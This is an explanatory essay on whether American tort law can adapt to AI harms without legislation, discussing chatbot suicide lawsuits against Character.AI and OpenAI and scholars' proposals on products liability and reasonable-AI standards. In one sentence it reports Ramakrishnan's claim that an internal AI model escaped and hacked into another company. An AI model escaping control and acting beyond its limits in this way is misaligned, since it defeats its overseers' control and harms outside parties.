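# Can the common law of torts adapt to AI harms without legislation? The debate among tort scholars

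## What does tort law already say about AI, and who can change it?

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury, usually for money. In the United States, judges built most of it case by case, and such judge-made rules are called common law, as distinct from the statutes that legislatures pass. Common-law rules apply to a new technology as soon as it injures someone, even if no legislature has passed a law about it. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), therefore expects them to provide most of the governance of foundation models (general-purpose AI models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses) for as long as there is little regulation that applies before harm occurs.

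Scholars disagree about how well existing tort rules fit AI. Catherine Sharkey would start from the law of defective products, Ryan Abbott would hold some AI systems to the standard of a reasonable person, and others think certain gaps need a statute. They all argue about the same small set of doctrines, most of which came up in one Florida lawsuit.

In April 2023 Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, downloaded Character.AI, an app on which users chat with AI "characters". According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted to it, especially to a character modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with that character. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, where the founders had earlier built similar models. The defendants moved to dismiss, which required the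 judge to take the complaint's factual allegations as true and decide only whether they plausibly amounted to a legal wrong. In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all the claims proceed (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, 2025). Nobody had proved anything at that point, so the ruling gives only limited support to conclusions about liability.

### What an injured person has to prove

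Negligence is liability for carelessness. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused damage of a kind that courts compensate.

Duty was the hardest element for Garcia to establish. Florida courts do not hold one person liable for another's suicide unless a legal duty existed, and that duty usually comes from taking custody of the person, as a hospital does with a patient. Garcia conceded that Character Technologies never had physical custody of her son, and the court found no authority for treating control over an app as a substitute. The court instead found a duty under a 1992 decision of the Florida Supreme Court, which held that anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others must take care to reduce it if they are in a position to control it. Garcia met this test by alleging that the defendants knew the risks.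 She alleged, for instance, that Google employees had raised concerns that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's text.

A defendant breaches a duty of care by failing to do what a reasonably careful person would have done, given how likely and serious the harm was and how burdensome the precaution. What other firms in the industry do is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. Gregory Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, traces this rule to a 1905 treatise on elevator accidents. Under it, a chatbot company could not win simply by showing that its rivals also skipped age checks. Whether anyone in Garcia's case had been careless was a question for a jury.

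Causation has a factual side (the harm would not have happened without the breach) and a legal side (the link is not too remote). Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known of its dangers. The defendants replied that she should have pleaded that she habitually read software warnings or monitored her son's devices, but the court knew of no rule requiring that.

A death plainly counts as damage. Distress on its own often does not, and pure economic loss (financial loss without injury to the claimant's body or property) is also hard to recover in negligence. The court permanently dismissed only one claim, Garcia's separate claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts typically expect offensive physical contact for that tort, and in any case the conduct was directed at her son, in her absence.

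Products liability focuses on the product sold rather than the defendant's conduct. The claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes digests of case law to guide courts. Its Restatement (Third) of Torts recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes one unit differ from the maker's own design, such as a hairline crack in a single bottle. A design defect is present in every unit. A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger. Garcia relied on this third kind of defect in her claim about what she would have done had she known.

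Courts use two tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a piece from a University of Minnesota law journal, recounts that the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide after long use of ChatGPT, rely on this test in their case against OpenAI. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if some change would have prevented enough expected harm to outweigh its expense and any lost usefulness. Suppose, with invented figures, that an age check would cost a chatbot firm $3 million a year, including lost customers, and would prevent an expected $5 million in injuries. The design without the check would be defective, but it would not be if the check prevented only $2 million in injuries.

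The risk-utility test closely resembles the weighing of precautions in negligence. As Dickinson notes, design and warning claims in products liability have moved back toward fault, because the plaintiff must usually show a reasonable alternative design or an inadequate warning. Only manufacturing defect claims remain fully strict, meaning that the plaintiff need not prove carelessness, although products liability as a whole has a reputation for being strict. The choice of test therefore matters to someone injured by software that outsiders cannot inspect, who generally needs experts to describe a better design under risk-utility but may not need them under consumer expectations. States differ on which test to use. California courts allow either, and the Florida Supreme Court kept consumer expectations in 2015 although the Third Restatement favours risk-utility.

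### Is software a product?

The products liability rules apply only if the thing that caused the harm is a product. If it is a service, the injured person must prove negligence. So Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, and Garcia answered that it had features of both a product and a service.

Florida adopted section 402A of the Restatement (Second) as its rule, and that section gives only tangible examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. The Third Restatement also starts with tangible goods, but adds items like electricity when people buy and use them in a sufficiently similar way. Courts have long refused to treat ideas and words as products, and on that ground they rejected claims by families who blamed video games for killings, as well as a claim over *Dungeons & Dragons* books. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida found that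 courts were split on online platforms. In 2023 a California state judge called Facebook more like a service, leaving aside whether its recommendation algorithms might be products. The same year a federal judge in California examined the functions of several social media apps and found the alleged defects comparable to defects in physical goods. A Florida trial court had treated Lyft's app as a product in 2022, in a suit by someone a Lyft driver had hit.

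The Garcia ruling followed that approach. The court treated Character.AI as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included missing age checks, no way to filter out indecent content, and characters that mimic human habits down to a "typing" indicator. The distinction is workable for age checks but harder to apply to human mannerisms, since a stammering "uhm" is both a design choice and a piece of text. The court let the claims proceed because the harmful conversations would have been impossible without the alleged design defects, but a plaintiff could say the same of almost any harmful output.

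The defendants argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred every claim because the chatbot's output was speech that users had a right to receive. The court agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. But it was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the defendants had pointed to protected media such as video games without explaining how a language model's words were expressive in the same way. If a higher court held that such output was protected speech, its ruling would constrain legislatures as well as judges, since neither can override the Constitution.

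The title of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* (2025) is broader than the ruling it describes, which was one federal trial judge's reading of one state's law on a preliminary motion. Other courts are free to disagree, and American states have not settled the question. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's law blog, raises the possibility that early plaintiff wins like this one offer false hope.

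### How judges changed the law before

In the nineteenth century, a person hurt by a badly made machine often could not sue the manufacturer unless the two had a contract. A Wisconsin court dismissed a claim against an elevator maker on that ground in 1895. New York's highest court rejected the rule for negligence claims in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), but the injured buyer still had to show that the maker had been careless.

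In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in the hand of Gladys Escola, a California waitress, who could not say what the bottler had done wrong. The California Supreme Court still upheld her award under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident that does not normally happen without it. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but argued that if juries were going to infer negligence from an exploding bottle, courts should say openly that a manufacturer is liable when a defect in its product injures someone. He reasoned that the manufacturer can anticipate hazards that the public cannot and can spread the cost of injuries across all its customers, while the victim rarely knows enough about the manufacturing process to identify what went wrong.

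No other justice joined him. Nineteen years later, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), Traynor wrote the same rule into California law for a unanimous court, in a case about a man hit by a piece of wood while using a home power tool. The ALI put a version into section 402A in 1965. Florida's Supreme Court adopted that version in 1976, extended it to bystanders in the same case, and extended it again in 1994 to companies that lease out products. Each time, the Florida judges acted without waiting for a statute, after considering the purpose of strict liability and what other states had done.

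The episode is the best evidence that courts can remake the common law when fault becomes too hard to prove. It also shows how long that can take, since the Florida decision came thirty-two years after Traynor's concurrence.

### Where AI strains the rules

The strain on tort law that scholars discuss most is the opacity of AI systems. Traynor's victim could not see inside the bottling plant, and with many AI systems even the maker cannot fully see how they work. Dickinson gives the example of an autonomous truck that accelerates into a traffic jam because its neural network has classified the stopped cars as background scenery. No engineer wrote that mistake, and the plaintiff may have no faulty line of code to show a jury.

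Behaviour that changes after release raises a different difficulty. Under the Third Restatement, a product is defective if it contains a defect at the time of sale or distribution. That moment is easy to identify for a bottle, but a system that its developer keeps updating, or that adapts to its users, may behave differently months later. Even Character.AI's characters varied with what each user typed and the "persona" the user adopted, though how much they varied was unclear from the pleadings.

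Finally, several companies may contribute to the same harm. Garcia also sued Google because, she alleged, Character Technologies had built its model with Google's technology and ran it on Google's chips and cloud service. Under products liability law, the maker of a component is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration caused the defect. The court found her allegations sufficient. A model that thousands of unrelated firms download and modify would be a harder case. In the American Law Institute's *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Mark Geistfeld, a torts scholar at New York University, listed the layered supply chain among the hard questions, along with AI systems' opacity, growing autonomy and general-purpose character.

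### Who can change the law

Courts can change tort law when a case reaches them and lasts long enough for a ruling. A state's highest court has final authority over that state's common law, and a federal court hearing a tort case generally applies state law as best it can. But most suits, including Garcia's, end before any appeal. Her case settled in 2026, so the order on the motion to dismiss is the last substantial ruling on her claims.

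Around the start of February 2026, a San Francisco judge brought together a group of suits against OpenAI so that one court could handle their shared evidence and legal issues. The California Superior Court's coordination order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), includes the Raine case. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) puts the number of suits at thirteen, while the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) puts it at twelve. In April, a federal judge refused to pause a related suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

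The plaintiffs' firm Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October. Later that month, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over a schedule that ChatGPT had allegedly drawn up for reducing her seizure medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A full count of pending suits is hard to find. Duty remains in dispute. In a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

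In October, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Behind the Curtain* that AI lawsuits were in discovery, the stage at which the parties must hand over evidence, and headed toward juries. As of early December 2026, there seems to have been no jury verdict or appellate ruling in a chatbot injury case. For chatbots, the doctrine that scholars are debating is based on preliminary orders.

Legislatures can replace a common-law rule outright, and Ramakrishnan notes that some have begun to change the liability rules for AI developers. Legislatures can also shape tort law indirectly. The court let Garcia proceed with the claim that the defendants had broken a Florida criminal statute on sexual transmissions to children under 16 and that the breach itself amounted to negligence.

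The ALI has no power to make law, though section 402A shows how much its drafting can matter. In October 2024 its Council approved a project on civil liability for AI, which Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan now lead as "reporters", the ALI's term for principal drafters. The project will produce Principles instead of a Restatement because, Geistfeld said at the launch, there was not yet enough case law to restate. The ALI addresses Principles mainly to legislatures, agencies and private bodies, and to courts where an area is very new. This project covers bodily injury and property damage but not defamation, privacy or copyright, so claims of purely psychological harm from chatbots may fall outside it. The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* page names Sharkey among the participants, alongside judges, lawyers for injured plaintiffs, and lawyers from OpenAI, Anthropic,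 Google and xAI. The American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* meeting notice lists a draft for discussion on 26 June 2026.

The reporters may find it hard to stay neutral between doctrines. Ramakrishnan has defended negligence in print as the main basis for governing foundation models, while The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* page includes the abstract of an article in favor of returning to the strict liability of section 402A.

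England has a similar exercise under way. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which explains how the common law is likely to treat new technologies, took comments until 13 February 2026 on a draft statement about AI harms. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's summary of the draft, ordinary negligence principles can handle most cases, AI itself cannot be liable because it has no legal personality, and Britain's strict product liability statute of 1987 probably does not cover standalone software.

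### The case for leaving the law alone

Dickinson goes further than the taskforce, arguing that general-purpose law almost never needs rewriting for a new machine and that courts mostly have to work out how existing law applies to it. He gives the example of early elevator accidents, to which judges applied the ordinary duty of reasonable care, while legislatures produced oddities such as a Minnesota law that required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people. He expects the same of AI, and thinks hasty statutes would entrench the largest firms.

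He acknowledges that opacity is a hard problem and offers several options for accidents in which nobody can find the fault. Courts could leave victims to bear the loss and let people insure against it. They could impose truly strict liability. They could use *res ipsa loquitur*, the doctrine on which Gladys Escola won. In litigation over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars, a federal court let a claim proceed under that doctrine even though the plaintiff's expert could not identify the precise software bug. Or courts could adopt a proposal by Mihailis Diamantis, under which an AI system counts as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all the humans and machines doing the task.

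This is a strong argument that judges can act without a statute, but a weaker one that they need only apply existing doctrine. *Res ipsa loquitur* is existing doctrine, but strict liability for all AI injuries would be a new rule, as Traynor's was, and Diamantis's average would be new too. The elevator example doesn't fully prove Dickinson's point. By his own account, legislatures were soon passing laws on safety clutches and automatic doors, so it is hard to know how safe elevators would have become under negligence law alone.

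## Can products liability handle AI that learns and cannot be fully explained?

Ramakrishnan calls Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, probably the most prominent defender of products liability for AI. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, Sharkey (2024) responds to critics who think AI needs wholly new rules because it keeps changing after release. She argues that judges have already adapted products liability to cars and mass-produced goods and can adapt it again. She relies on examples from fracking and prescription drugs and on a Supreme Court decision about asbestos.

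### What lawsuits can reveal about a new risk

When American energy companies took up fracking, pumping fluid into shale at high pressure to release oil and gas, nobody knew how badly it might contaminate groundwater. Regulators could hardly have written good rules in advance, and hasty ones might have held back the technique or entrenched bad incentives. Tort law could operate without that knowledge. In Sharkey's account, injured people sue, their cases produce information about the danger, companies try different precautions, and regulators later turn the best of these into general rules. She thinks AI is at the same early stage. As evidence, she quotes Robert Califf, then head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that approves drugs and medical devices, who said in 2023 that the leading AI companies wanted regulation but had no good suggestions for how to do it.

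The fracking example is weak evidence that lawsuits reveal dangers, because Sharkey cites no fracking lawsuit that uncovered a danger regulators had missed. She reports a remark by Thomas Merrill, a legal scholar whose work she draws on, that many of the feared risks never materialised. That is a reason to try a technology before regulating it heavily, but it is little evidence of what anyone learned from lawsuits. Merrill also did not want to rely on tort law alone. Merrill and Schizer (2015), in *The Shale Oil and Gas Revolution, Hydraulic Fracturing, and Water Contamination*, proposed regulations based on best practices, with liability rules as a backstop. Sharkey reviewed their proposal for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, and complained that they had avoided the question of whether an agency or a court should decide that a company had broken such a regulation.

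Drugs are a better example. A manufacturer must run three phases of clinical trials before the FDA will approve a drug, but doctors learn much more once a larger and more varied population takes it. The manufacturer is then supposed to report any new evidence of harm to the FDA, which may require a new warning. Patients can sue a manufacturer that fails to do so. In a second essay, *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) quotes the Supreme Court's view that the FDA has limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that tort suits uncover unknown hazards. She adds that the Third Restatement recognises a duty to warn of substantial risks discovered after a sale. This partly answers the worry that a product must be defective when it is sold, since a chatbot company could be liable for failing to warn of a danger it discovered six months after launch.

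But a drug's chemistry stays the same, while an AI system that learns can change, so evidence about an earlier version may not hold for the current one. The FDA has run into this problem with medical devices. At first it approved only AI software whose algorithms stayed fixed in use. In April 2023 it outlined a procedure under which a manufacturer describes its planned changes in advance, assesses their risks, and can then make them without a new application each time. Courts would probably struggle to run a similar procedure, because judges see a system only after it has hurt someone.

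### A regulator as well as the courts

Sharkey wants tort suits to work alongside a regulator that gets involved early. She cites 23andMe, which sells genetic tests to consumers, as a cautionary example. The FDA notified the company in 2010 that its tests needed approval, and in 2013 ordered it to stop marketing them. In the meantime, 23andMe built a large private database of genetic information, which gave it an edge over later competitors.

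In Sharkey's model, stricter review by the regulator leaves less room for lawsuits. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal law blocks most product claims over medical devices that have passed the FDA's most rigorous review, which averages about 1,200 hours. Claims over devices that went through a quicker 20-hour check can go ahead. Sharkey would have courts let a suit proceed if the plaintiff has evidence of a risk that the agency has not yet considered.

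Judges can therefore carry out only part of her proposal, because they can extend products liability to chatbots but cannot set up an agency to review them. Ramakrishnan points out that makers of other dangerous products test them partly because a regulator may punish them if they don't, and AI developers face no comparable regime. He also argues that the threat of lawsuits can discourage research into risks. A company that finds a danger creates evidence that its product causes harm and that it knew, which can expose it to punitive damages. Lawsuits can also encourage testing, because good records can help a defendant. OpenAI's answer to the Raine family's suit, for example, relies on the testing it did before releasing GPT-4o. Still, the risk of discouraging research weakens Sharkey's analogy, because drug companies have to run trials whether or not they fear being sued.

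Ifeoma Ajunwa, who reviewed Sharkey's essay for Jotwell, welcomed the framework as a stopgap but worried that AI companies would "break things and pay damages later". She also doubted that products liability could compensate people for harm to their privacy or reputation, which is hard to quantify.

### Choosing who should pay

An AI injury may involve the developer of a model, the deployer that built an app on it, and the user who typed the prompt. Sharkey wants courts to look for the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The idea comes from Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar and later a judge. Sharkey sees it applied in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019).

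Kenneth McAfee and John DeVries were Navy veterans who developed cancer after exposure to asbestos on ships. The ships' pumps, blowers and turbines needed asbestos insulation or parts to work, but the manufacturers had often delivered the equipment without asbestos, which the Navy added later. Because the makers of the asbestos parts had gone bankrupt, the veterans and their wives sued the equipment makers for failing to warn them. Six justices held that a manufacturer must warn if its product requires a part, it has reason to know that the part will make the finished product dangerous, and it has no reason to think users will realise this. Citing Calabresi, they reasoned that the equipment maker will often be better placed to warn than the part maker, because it knows what the finished product is. According to Sharkey, the three dissenters also looked for the cheapest cost avoider, but picked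 the makers of the asbestos parts.

Sharkey applies *DeVries* to an image generator. She compares the generator to the turbine, and the child abuse imagery on which some users retrain it to the asbestos. She suggests that the developer may have to warn people or build in safeguards once it learns what those users are doing. *DeVries* supports this less than she implies. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected liability for combinations that are merely foreseeable, and described its rule as "tightly cabined". The rule applies only where the product needs the dangerous part to function as intended, and an image generator works well without abusive training data. The claim was also for negligence under federal maritime law, where the justices act as a common-law court, so state courts are free to ignore the decision. Sharkey's essay wrongly describes the claim as one under state tort law.

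The majority's reasoning might even favour the developers of foundation models. The justices doubted that a parts maker could give a useful warning, since it may know only that its part could end up in any number of products. This fairly describes a company whose model thousands of other firms adapt. On this reading, the deployer should give the warning, although the Court left open the possibility that a parts maker sometimes has a duty too. Sharkey, however, cites a California ruling that component makers may be in the best position to ensure safety.

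She also claims that the cheapest-cost-avoider approach avoids the problem of unexplainable AI, because a court no longer has to attribute each output to a single party. This seems right for choosing between defendants, but the plaintiff must still prove defect and causation. Suppose a chatbot tells a man to double his heart medication, and he dies. The developer could clearly have prevented this more cheaply than he could. That doesn't prove that a better design would have saved him, or that the model was defective, since it may have made a rare mistake of a kind that any affordable design would sometimes make. In *DeVries*, by contrast, the hazard was a known substance, and the justices only had to decide who should have warned about it.

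### Weighing a safeguard

Most American courts judge a design by some version of the risk-utility test. Suppose a chatbot company could retrain its model to end conversations about self-harm and refer the user to a crisis line, and that this safeguard would cost $2 million a year and prevent $5 million of expected harm. Because the safeguard would prevent more harm than it costs, a design without it is defective.

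This safeguard is harder to assess than a guard on a saw because it will also cut off novelists, nurses and grieving people. Suppose it blocks two million harmless conversations a year. If each is worth $1 to the user, the full cost of the safeguard is $4 million and the design is still defective, but at $2 each the full cost is $6 million and the design is not defective. The jury's verdict on a death would then depend on a guess about the value of a conversation. Ramakrishnan gives an example with higher stakes, in which a developer that trains an open model not to help anyone cause a pandemic unavoidably limits the model's use in legitimate biological research.

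Retraining makes the calculation harder still, because it adjusts the same numerical weights that produce the model's other behaviour, whereas adding a guard to a saw leaves the motor unchanged. A model trained to avoid talk of self-harm might also start refusing questions about the safe dose of a painkiller. If that led to $1.5 million of expected harm, the safeguard would cost $5.5 million in total even with each lost conversation valued at $1, and leaving it out would no longer be a defect. Nobody can work out this side effect without retraining the model and testing it, which the company is far better equipped to do than a bereaved family.

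The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal when the numbers are unclear. Under California's standard jury instruction, once the plaintiff shows that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In a state that follows the Third Restatement, the plaintiff must instead identify a reasonable alternative design, so a family could lose there on the same evidence that would win in California.

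Some precautions are not part of a product's design. A jury could hardly call it a flaw in the model that the company did not spend its $2 million on staff to read flagged conversations. Ramakrishnan accepts that a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, is plausibly part of its design. But developers find a model's weights through an automated process of trial and error, and he thinks asking jurors about an "alternative design" would confuse them when the real complaint is that the company tested too little. In many states a plaintiff can add a negligence claim, but this may not solve the problem. In a 1998 case about the Chevrolet Blazer, a California appeals court held that if the car's design was not defective, General Motors could not have been negligent in designing it.

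### How the argument developed in 2026

In February 2026, Sharkey returned to the black box problem in *Untangling AI Liability*, written with Kenneth Abraham, a torts scholar at the University of Virginia. They argue that the problem is a smaller obstacle than many scholars suppose, because several existing standards are based on outcomes. A court can ask whether the defendant behaved reasonably, whether the design was defective, or whether an output was defamatory without knowing how the system produced it.

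This is a better answer than the cheapest cost avoider. An expert could run a chatbot with and without a safeguard through the same 10,000 test conversations and count the dangerous replies, without explaining any of them. If the count fell from 40 to 10 (invented figures again), that would be good evidence that a safer design was available. A fall from 40 to 30 might still justify a cheap safeguard, but it would not show that the safeguard would probably have saved a particular victim. The expert would also need the version of the model that the victim used, which the developer may have since replaced.

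Abraham and Sharkey also reject any single rule for all AI. They think it would usually be unworkable to treat every AI system as a product, or every one as a service. They would apply negligence to some uses, products liability or strict liability to others, and legislated rules to the rest. Accepting a role for legislatures is a significant concession by Sharkey to those who say the courts need help. The approach would also require judges to go against a long trend, since by Abraham and Sharkey's own account the common law has spent centuries moving from many separate rules toward one general standard of care.

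Kyle Logue, a law professor at the University of Michigan, would base liability on the type of harm. His *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* proposes that manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of their AI systems, regardless of fault, so nobody would need to find a defect in the black box. He sets three conditions: the enterprise must be the cheapest cost avoider that liability can influence, consumers must be unable to respond to the risk themselves, and the remaining risk must be insurable. AI that gives financial advice fails the last condition, because a market crash hits every client at once and an adviser made to pay for it would become the insurer of the whole market. Logue would leave such advice under existing duties of care and loyalty, with strict liability for errors in carrying out a transaction. The distinction may be less clear than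 it sounds, because a faulty software update could also affect every car in a fleet at once.

Logue sketches a federal statute for physical injuries, modelled on workers' compensation, with fixed benefits in place of tort claims. He thinks courts could also move toward enterprise liability gradually, without a statute. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, explains why enterprise liability might hurt the people it is meant to protect. Most accident victims already have health insurance. If the company's liability insurer must cover the same injuries, customers pay for that cover twice, once in their own premiums and again in the price of the product. They benefit only if strict liability prevents enough injuries to offset the extra cost.

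Logue also starts from health insurance but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that the manufacturer should bear the cost, because insurers do not raise a customer's premium for using a risky AI product and customers therefore have no financial reason to avoid it. The two scholars disagree about how much safer strict liability would make AI products, and too few claims have been decided so far to measure this. A legislature could at least reduce the double cover by specifying which insurer pays first, which a judge deciding a single injury claim has much less room to do.

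Geistfeld would rather return to what he takes to be the original meaning of section 402A. The Third Restatement treats a product as malfunctioning if it departs from its maker's intended design. An airbag that inflates exactly as specified has not malfunctioned, even if the passenger is hurt. AI developers, however, tend to write their safety aims as outcomes, such as avoiding crashes. Every crash then departs from the intended design, so the developer is strictly liable however well it built the system. Geistfeld objects that this would penalise companies for adding safeguards. His test is whether the system performed more dangerously than adequately warned consumers would expect. A company that told its customers plainly that its filter misses some harmful content would not be liable for every miss. This test is difficult to apply to a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, who never saw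 the warning.

### People who bought nothing

Bystanders can sue under products liability, but Ramakrishnan fears that courts will keep judging products by their customers' expectations. After the Oklahoma City bombing, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against a fertilizer manufacturer because the plaintiffs could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. Victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model might lose for a similar reason, since the model did just what the attacker wanted. The risk-utility test is less vulnerable to this objection because it can take account of harm to everyone, but Ramakrishnan thinks judges can still bring in reasoning about consumers when they apply it.

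His other objection is that products liability applies only to companies that sell or otherwise commercially distribute a product. There is no sale if an insider steals a model's weights and uses them to kill people, or if an enemy intercepts weights on their way to a government laboratory. OpenAI staff have already carried a model's weights to Los Alamos in locked briefcases. A company is almost certainly outside products liability too if it publishes its weights for free, with no commercial motive, or uses a model only internally. Ramakrishnan reports that one such internal model has already escaped and hacked into another company. Negligence has no such limit, and in 2008 the Florida Supreme Court recognised that an organisation holding anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use.

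Courts could extend products liability to these cases, as some did for leases. Ramakrishnan replies that the rest of the doctrine would then apply too. Everyone in the chain of distribution is liable for a defective product, so if a free release counted as distribution, a hobbyist who put the model into a free app could also be strictly liable. Judges could exempt hobbyists, but each exception makes the law harder to predict.

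None of this shows that products liability is wrong for a chatbot offered to the public, and Ramakrishnan does not say it is. He grants that reshaping the doctrine rather than abandoning it is reasonable and may be correct. He is even open to strict liability for egregious behaviour, such as validating a user's plainly psychotic delusions. Courts could also replace the consumer expectations test with the safety that people in general are entitled to expect, the standard that the European directive of 1985 used to define a defect. But he doubts that American judges or legislators have much interest in that, and thinks they are unlikely to extend products liability to stolen weights or internal use. He would rather have judges develop negligence law, which already applies whether or not anyone has made a sale.

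## Should AI be judged by the reasonable-person standard?

When a driverless car hits a pedestrian, a court could apply negligence law's reasonable-person standard to the car's driving or to the work of the engineers who built it, and the choice could determine whether the pedestrian wins. Ryan Abbott, a law professor, argues that courts should judge the driving.

### Comparing the machine with a person

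Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, describes three crane accidents. In the first, a human operator mistakes the drop-off point and lands a steel frame on a passer-by. In the second, a crane tips over in normal use. In the third, an unmanned crane run by a computer makes the same mistake as the human operator. Abbott says current law treats the unmanned crane like the one that tipped over, because both are defective products. He would treat it like the human operator, because the computer was doing the operator's job. A court would ask whether a reasonable person would have dropped the frame there and, if not, would order the manufacturer to pay.

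To get this treatment, the supplier would have to prove that its machine is probably safer, on average, than a person. Until then, strict liability would still apply. If a carmaker predicted one death per 200 million miles and victims showed that the real figure was one per 50 million, strict liability would return. The test is overall safety, so a driverless car that was unusually bad at avoiding white cars would still qualify if it had fewer crashes in total.

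Abbott argues that stricter rules for machines discourage companies from using them to replace more dangerous humans. Suppose a human driver causes one death per 100 million miles and a computer causes one per billion. If each drives ten billion miles, 110 people die. Making the computer ten times safer reduces the total to 101, but replacing the human with a second computer, without improving either computer, reduces it to 20.

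This shows that getting people to use safe machines can matter more than perfecting them, but it doesn't show that strict liability hinders their use. In a hypothetical example, human drivers crash 20 times and a driverless fleet crashes 4 times over the same distance. If the fleet's maker had to pay for every crash, it would pay for 4. If the human drivers were careless in 15 of their crashes, they and their insurers would pay for 15. The safer machine is cheaper to insure even under strict liability. Abbott's worry applies better to a machine that is only slightly safer than human drivers, since the maker of a fleet with 18 crashes would pay for all 18, while the human drivers would still pay for 15.

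Sharkey replies that products liability also rewards care. A carmaker could be liable if consumers had come to expect superhuman safety, or if a reasonable alternative design would have cut the risk even slightly across many cars. She adds that the usual risk-utility test is already close to negligence. So the gap Abbott wants to close is narrower than he suggests.

Abbott's rule could even be stricter than the risk-utility test. When courts judge the single act, the fleet's maker must pay for a crash that an attentive human would have avoided, even if no affordable redesign would have prevented it. Under the risk-utility test, the maker might not have to pay for that crash. Abbott accepts the stricter result because he thinks accident victims are entitled to careful conduct, however good the machine's design.

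### Comparing crash rates

If courts judged the fleet by its overall crash rate instead, its maker would pay for none of the 4 crashes, because 4 is far below 20. Diamantis (2025) takes this approach in *Reasonable AI*. His benchmark is the combined injury rate of humans and AI systems doing the same task. He thinks machines would meet a purely human benchmark too easily, and that many fields have too few AI systems for an AI-only benchmark.

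The combined rate becomes a stricter standard as safer machines spread. Suppose driverless cars as safe as the invented fleet do a tenth of all driving. The combined rate is then 18.4 crashes over the chosen distance, and a small rival fleet with 6 crashes easily meets the standard. Once driverless cars do nine-tenths of the driving, the combined rate falls to 5.6 and the same rival is negligent.

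Diamantis argues that his standard would lead firms to release all the algorithms that make people safer overall, and no others. But the standard gives firms less reason to improve an algorithm that already passes. A firm whose fleet had 4 crashes could leave a fault unrepaired even if it were cheap to fix, and the person hurt in the avoidable crash would get nothing because other people had been safe.

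Ramakrishnan doubts that courts can find a suitable baseline. Suppose nearly all competent doctors come to use the same diagnostic model, and it misdiagnoses a patient. The model's error rate would then be practically the same as the profession's, so comparing the two could not show negligence. A court could use the profession's error rate from before doctors adopted the model, but that figure would become less relevant as medicine changed.

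A court may have nothing to compare a general-purpose model with. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI assistant that runs a house and malfunctions, burning the house down. No human does that job, so a court could look instead at other AI assistants, but it would have to decide whether to group them by underlying model, computing power or task, and whether to count the software that another company had built around the model. He sees no principled way to choose.

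This objection has little force for cars, since crashes per mile mean much the same for any driver, but it is far more serious for chatbots. In the Raine family's case, a court could reach opposite conclusions depending on whether it compared ChatGPT with a therapist or with a search engine.

Abbott's focus on the single act avoids the need for an average once the machine has qualified. But it resembles vicarious liability, under which an employer answers for an employee's wrong, and Ramakrishnan thinks this directs attention to the wrong party. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If the model made up the answer, a court might compare it to a professional who invents facts. If the model took the answer from a faulty database that its developer had supplied, the court would have to decide whether the model was reasonable to trust its developer. Ramakrishnan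 finds this absurd, because the court should be asking whether the developer was careless in choosing the database. Abbott could reply that he judges only the outward act, but a court would still have to decide what information the imaginary reasonable person had.

A company can also be careless even when each of its models acts reasonably. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a user's conversation with one model suggests that she is suicidal. A week later, a different model from the same company answers her question about tall buildings nearby. The company had a warning that the second model lacked. Vicarious liability also would not ordinarily cover a model that someone has downloaded, because it no longer acts on the developer's behalf.

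### Comparing people with machines

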